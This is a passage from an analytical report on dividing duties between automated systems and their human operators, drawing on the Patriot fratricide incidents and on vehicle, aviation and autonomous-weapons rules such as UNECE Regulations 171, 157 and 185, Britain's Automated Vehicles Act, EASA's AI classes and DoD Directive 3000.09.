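Some of the failures fit more than one class. If interference caused the false track before the F/A-18 was lost, the immediate failure was basic, because the radar delivered bad data. But it was also a design failure, because the Army had placed several powerful radars in the same area and a designer could have foreseen the interference. The Vincennes failure fits best under coordination, since Aegis had the right altitude but did not make the altitude trend easy to see.

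The Tornado shootdown was a systemic failure. A working IFF would have prevented the launch, and narrower criteria, better communications or a different route home might have too. Engineers need to know where to start, so classifying each contributing failure separately is more useful than calling the whole accident systemic. The basic failures need repairs and warnings, such as the IFF check the RAF introduced for every aircraft after take-off. The design failures need a new rule, and the coordination failures need better displays and commands.

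The classes have no obvious place for the training, the staffing or the communications equipment that was still in transit. Van Paassen and colleagues designed them mainly for people who build automation, and meant them to complement an older scheme by Skraaning and Jamieson that has a separate category for human and organisational slips. An investigator would need a similar category to classify roughly half of the inquiries' findings about Patriot.

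### A procedure for other systems

The same analysis works before an accident, and for systems other than weapons.

1. List the functions that the whole job requires, including those that no machine performs. For Patriot, this list would include knowing where friendly aircraft are.
2. Assign each automated function to a layer according to what the machine decides: how to hold a value, whether a condition is met, or which steps to take.
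3. For each function and each mode, write down what the operator has to decide and what evidence she has. Note whether that evidence comes from the same sensor or classification that she is supposed to check.
4. Compare the time she has with the time she needs to notice, understand, decide and act.
5. If the evidence is missing or the time is too short, change the design or move the decision to an earlier point.

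The table applies the procedure to Patriot as it was in 2003.

| Function | Operator's decision | Separate evidence | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a missile (manipulator) | Whether to abort it | Any identification that arrives after launch | Seconds | Useful as a last resort only |
| Classifying an anti-radiation missile (rule-based) | Whether to believe the label | IFF, the battalion's picture of the airspace | About a minute | Needs a fast link to the battalion |
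| Firing at a ballistic missile in automatic mode (rule-based) | Whether to stop the launch | Reports from radars that don't share the same fault | Often too short to ask for permission | Decide the conditions for automatic mode in advance |
| Choosing criteria and restrictions (goal-based) | Which threats to expect, where friendly aircraft may fly | Intelligence reports, flight plans | Hours or days | The best time to prevent an error |

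The second row shows why missing communications mattered. Suppose the crew need 10 seconds to notice the track and try IFF, the battalion needs 20 seconds to check its picture, and the crew need 5 seconds to decide. If passing the question and answer through a neighbouring battery takes 35 seconds, the total is 70 seconds, which is longer than the minute available. A direct link that takes 15 seconds would reduce the total to 50. These times are invented, but an army can measure the real ones in an exercise.

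The procedure gives a result much like the third row for automatic emergency braking in a car, because the driver has no time to check the radar. A driver using a route planner usually has minutes to question a route, and the more likely problem is that her only evidence comes from the map the planner used.

An analyst should then repeat the last three steps with one source of evidence removed at a time. For the battery that shot down the Tornado, removing IFF would have left only the system's own label and a slow radio link, a poor basis for deciding to fire. An analyst could have found this before the war without knowing which aircraft's IFF would fail or when.

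## How regulators divide duties between machine and operator

A regulator must decide whether to approve a design and, if so, what the operator must watch, what the machine must detect and who is responsible for a failure. An analyst can recommend a different design if the operator lacks the evidence or time for a decision.

### When the driver must always watch

Many countries base their vehicle rules on those of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver assistance that both steers and controls speed, which is level 2 on the SAE scale. The driver must constantly monitor the road and the system, and remains responsible for whatever the car does. The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes, detect its own failures and "aim to" detect when it reaches the limits of its design conditions.

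UNECE leaves responsibility with the driver because the system cannot handle every situation, but this does not show that the driver can perform the duty. In the introduction to the regulation, UNECE warns that drivers tend to supervise a system less as it gets better, and may even mistake it for full automation. The regulation therefore sets deadlines for warning a driver who looks away. The table gives the latest time for each step above 10 km/h, and the distance a car covers by then at 30 m/s.

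| Time since she looked away | What the car must do | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask her to look at the road | 150 m |
| 8 s | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 240 m |
| 13 s | Instruct her to take control immediately | 390 m |
| 18 s | Start bringing itself to a safe stop | 540 m |

This is much faster than the older Tesla warnings that Cabrall and colleagues timed. But a driver can count as attentive again after looking at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds, if the manufacturer considers that long enough for the situation. The manufacturer must have a strategy for drivers who keep glancing up, although the regulation does not specify the details. UNECE acknowledges that the monitoring cannot directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

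The driver's duty is hardest to perform when the car cannot detect its own limits. The manufacturer must document any such limit and convince the approval authority that it does not make the system unsafe. It must also explain the system's limits to drivers, but UNECE notes that nobody can guarantee that drivers will read or understand the explanation. Suppose low sun reduces the distance at which a camera can recognise a stationary lorry from 150 m to 60 m, and the system does not detect the change. The driver is still responsible for supervising the system, but although she can see the glare, she cannot tell that the car now has only two seconds' warning at 30 m/s. NHTSA is investigating crashes in glare and dust that raise the same problem.

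UNECE also accepts that a car may not be able to follow every traffic rule in every country, and the driver's involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". That is reasonable if the car misreads a speed limit, because the driver can see the sign, but less convincing if the car starts a manoeuvre by itself. The original text required three seconds' notice of such a manoeuvre where possible. In the illustrative takeover described earlier, the driver needed 2.7 seconds to understand, decide and act after looking up, so even an attentive driver would have almost no margin.

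Countries later voted to remove references to manoeuvres started by the car from the original version because, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, nobody had yet proposed approving them. The regulation has since moved towards allowing them. A draft second series of amendments, sent for a vote in June 2026, covers such manoeuvres on ordinary roads and when the car does not ask the driver to keep her hands on the wheel. A separate proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would allow hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. The manufacturers' organisation OICA proposed that these roads must have a physical barrier between directions but need not ban pedestrians and cyclists.

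The meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) record two objections to this expansion. China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's representative asked a similar question. Norway also worried that the draft brought driver assistance too close to automated driving. The chair of the group that wrote the draft replied that each series of amendments adds new uses rather than correcting safety problems in earlier versions. This explains why the amendments are so frequent, but it does not answer the request for evidence. Norway's concern seems justified, since a system that changes lanes by itself while the driver's hands are in her lap feels very much like one that needs no supervision, but she still has to supervise it.

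### When the driver may look away

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, allows the driver to stop watching the road. It covers automated lane keeping on roads that have a central barrier and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, and amendments raised it to 130 km/h from 2023. The driver must stay in her seat with her belt fastened, ready to respond. The car must detect at least two signs every 30 seconds that she is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, and she can meet this test while watching a film.

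When the driver needs to take over, the car issues a transition demand. It must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself, although it may stop sooner after a severe failure. That is longer than the average time budget in the takeover experiments, and the car remains responsible for avoiding collisions during that time. At 130 km/h it covers 361 m in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², the usual maximum for this manoeuvre, it stops after another nine seconds and 163 m. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took 25.7 seconds to take over, by which time the car would already have stopped, possibly in a motorway lane. A slow response is much less dangerous here than under driver assistance, where the car may not have detected the obstacle.

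Neither regulation specifies who pays compensation or faces prosecution after a crash. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses this much more fully. A car qualifies as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. It must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, she cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. She must also be fit to drive in case the car hands control back.

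The company that obtains authorisation for the car is responsible to the regulator for how the car drives. Under an earlier law, the insurer must compensate victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The Act follows advice from the Law Commissions, the bodies that review British law, which cited research on how bad people are at passively monitoring automation. The Commissions concluded that a user-in-charge should not be legally expected to notice a problem unless the car alerts her.

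After a transition demand, the user-in-charge has a set period in which to take over. The car must drive itself during that period and deal safely with the situation if she doesn't respond, but her immunity ends when the period ends. Her legal position therefore depends on whether the period is long enough, which the authorisation process has to establish. The Act needs detailed regulations before it can work fully, and the government planned to complete them in the second half of 2027.

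### The new UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, countries voted for two sets of UN rules on automated driving systems, Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as aiming to set common safety requirements and a shared way of checking them. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives the parties to a 1958 agreement six months to object to Regulation 185. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them object, which means at least 13 of the 62. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected it to take effect in January 2027.

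The United States, Canada and China are not parties to the 1958 agreement. The second set of rules falls under a 1998 agreement. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that under this agreement each country starts its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and can decline if it gives reasons. The United States therefore has not yet settled its rules on what remote staff must do. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on remote assistance, and is taking comments until July 2027.

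According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, an automated driving system must perform all moment-to-moment driving at least as safely as a competent human driver. Some systems rely on a "fallback user" who takes over on request. These systems must check that the user is ready before handing over, and must bring the car to a controlled stop if the user does not respond. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) adds a clarification proposed by SAE that systems with or without a fallback user must aim to stop in a safe place after leaving their operating domain.

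Regulators found weaknesses in the handover rules before these had taken effect. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, proposed several changes, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists:

- If there is too little time for a handover, the car should stop safely instead of starting one.
- Before she counts as ready, the user should be in a position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover. The rules should also allow her to look at several areas that matter for driving, instead of a single one.
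- The car should reduce its control gradually as she takes over, and increase it again if the vehicle becomes unsafe.
- Films and other activities that the car provides should stop when the handover begins.

The first proposal addresses a duty that a person has no time to perform. A user who receives control two seconds before an obstacle would legally be driving but could not realistically avoid the collision. The third would prevent something like the sudden loss of correction on China Airlines Flight 006. The last should be uncontroversial, since Regulation 157 already requires on-board entertainment to stop after a transition demand.

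Regulators have also not settled where a driver can look and still count as watching the road. Regulation 171 excludes the dashboard. Guidance proposed for the new rules, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), lists the instrument display alongside the windscreen, windows and mirrors, and suggests that looking at one of these may sometimes be enough. A driver who checks the display may learn which mode the car is in without noticing a lorry ahead.

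Remote staff present a similar problem. Britain proposed separating remote driving from remote assistance, where a person supplies information and the software keeps driving. It also suggested considering requirements for what a car must do when expected help does not arrive. Waymo's backlog of requests during San Francisco's power cut showed that such help can be delayed.

### Aircraft and their crews

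The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's functions individually, which Kaliardos considered more informative than assigning the whole aircraft a level of automation. Its rules for large airliners require equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously, and to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. Another rule requires failures with worse consequences to be less probable. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which conventionally means less than once in a billion flight hours. The manufacturer must show that the design complies, and the pilot in command is responsible for the flight. In its 2024 roadmap for AI, the FAA warns against treating software as a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it.

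Regulators can approve each function separately and still rely on a bad assumption about the pilot. Boeing assumed that crews would respond to MCAS within three seconds, which effectively made the pilots responsible for part of the safety work. An approval process needs to test such assumptions with pilots who face the whole emergency, including the false warnings, as they would in flight.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI applications by how much authority the user keeps. The table summarises the scheme in EASA's 2024 guidance.

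| Class | What the AI application does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps her gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps her decide | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions under her direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under her supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts her if she has to step in | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

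EASA calls the first two classes assistance, the next two human–AI teaming and the last two advanced automation. Its detailed guidance covers only the first four. In November 2025, it proposed its first specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and invited comments until February 2026. These also focus on assistance and teaming, and EASA planned a second proposal to apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. Delaying the most advanced classes is sensible, because users in class 3A depend on an alert, so the machine has to detect its own failure early enough for them to understand it. On Air France 447, an immediate alert and a fast response did not prevent the crash.

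The same difficulty arises in the debate about smaller crews. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other rests, with both at the controls for take-off and landing. Supporters argue that the workload in cruise is low and that long flights would need fewer pilots. Pilots' unions object that the second pilot also catches errors and takes over if the first becomes ill.

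A study for EASA concluded in 2025 that researchers could not sufficiently show flights with one pilot at the controls to be as safe as today's two-pilot flights, given current cockpits. It raised concerns about fatigue, incapacitation, the loss of cross-checking and the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken. EASA then turned to how new cockpit technology could help two pilots. US airline rules also still require at least two.

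The captain of Air France 447 returned from his rest about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not work out the problem in time. A rule that counted a sleeping pilot as the backup would therefore assign a duty that the pilot might not have time to perform. Flight 447 also had two pilots at the controls, so the accident does not prove that a second pilot is enough. A fair test would compare one pilot with two in the same simulated emergencies, including some where the lone pilot has to wake the other.

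### Human judgment over weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not set a single level or require a person to approve each shot.

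American officials have defended this flexibility by arguing that the right level depends on the weapon, the setting and the type of fighting. A person can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to use a weapon, even if she doesn't choose each target. Patriot partly supports this view, because a crew may have no time to ask for permission to fire at a ballistic missile. But a judgment made in advance depends on the information behind it, and the 2003 crews worked with classification criteria that did not fit the threat in Iraq.

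The machine's duties are more specific. An autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame, area and other limits consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or seek further input from the operator. Its displays must be understandable to trained operators, give clear feedback on its status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The order to bring launchers to "ready" before the F/A-18 was lost would be a good test of the last requirement because, according to Hawley, it also released them to fire.

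Senior officials normally have to review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military uses it. Some supervised systems that defend crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they do not select people as targets. The military reason for the exemption is clear, but it applies where operators have the least time to intervene. Without the review, safeguards for these systems therefore depend mainly on testing and training. The directive requires realistic testing, and the people who authorise or operate the weapon must act with appropriate care and follow the laws of war.

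Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. A group of experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had until the end of 2026 to develop elements of a possible agreement by consensus, and was due to report to a review conference that November. Its drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines two positions. Many governments want a binding requirement for human control, while the United States has preferred "judgment", because "control" could imply that a person must direct the weapon throughout.

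The UN Secretary-General wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations, but the expert group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Even if governments agreed on wording, each country would still have to settle the hardest question, which is whether its operators have useful control in practice. An operator who has ten seconds to stop an engagement but needs twenty to check the target could meet a requirement for supervision and still be unable to check the target in time.

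### The duties compared

The table compares the main texts. The last column shows who remains responsible under each text. It does not show how a court would decide a case, because UN rules and the US directive do not replace national law.

| Text | The operator must watch | The machine must detect | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 171 | The road and the system, throughout | Failures, her attention, its limits where it can | Driver, for driving; manufacturer, for compliance |
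| Regulation 157 | For a transition demand | Hazards, the end of its domain, her availability | Manufacturer, for compliance; otherwise national law |
| Automated Vehicles Act | For a transition demand | Whatever safe driving requires | Authorised company, for driving |
| Regulation 185 | For a request, if the system needs a fallback user | Hazards, its limits, the user's readiness | Manufacturer, for compliance; otherwise national law |
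| FAA approval | Whatever the approved procedures assign her | Depends on the function | Manufacturer, for the design; pilot in command, for the flight |
| EASA's AI classes | Less in the higher classes | More in the higher classes | Depends on the approved use |
| Directive 3000.09 | Depends on the weapon and its use | Whether it can stay within set limits | Commanders and operators, for use; officials, for approval |

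Regulators can be most precise about manipulator functions. Regulation 171 normally limits the sideways acceleration the system may produce in a car to 3 m/s², and a driver must be able to overpower its steering with a force of at most 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kg. When the car detects that it is approaching a limit, it must warn the driver with enough lead time. If it reaches a limit and starts to leave its lane, it must keep helping as far as possible. These provisions address hidden control effort and sudden disconnection, two of the main problems in this layer, if the car can detect the limit.

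For rule-based functions, regulators focus on modes and priorities. A car with driver assistance must also have emergency braking, which the assistance may not switch off. After an emergency stop, the car may not drive on without the driver's input. The assistance is off whenever she starts the car, and when she switches it off, no other system may automatically take over the steering or speed. The driver can therefore rely on a few facts even if she doesn't remember most of the manual. The rules cannot ensure that she notices every change, and Regulation 171 allows the system to go into standby by itself, as long as it alerts her immediately.

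Goal-based functions are hardest to regulate with fixed limits, because nobody can test every plan in advance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the new rules on automated driving rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) and monitoring of cars in use. The regulator therefore depends heavily on the manufacturer's evidence. Japan has proposed examining whether end-to-end networks need their own requirements, because their decisions and the causes of accidents are hard to trace.

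The new UN rules also treat the choice of destination and route as separate from driving. A car may therefore satisfy every requirement for driving through a junction while a fleet planner keeps sending cars into a district without power. Britain's Act comes closer to covering this because it requires a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems during journeys without a user-in-charge. That operator will still need enough staff, and information about the whole fleet, to know when to stop sending cars.
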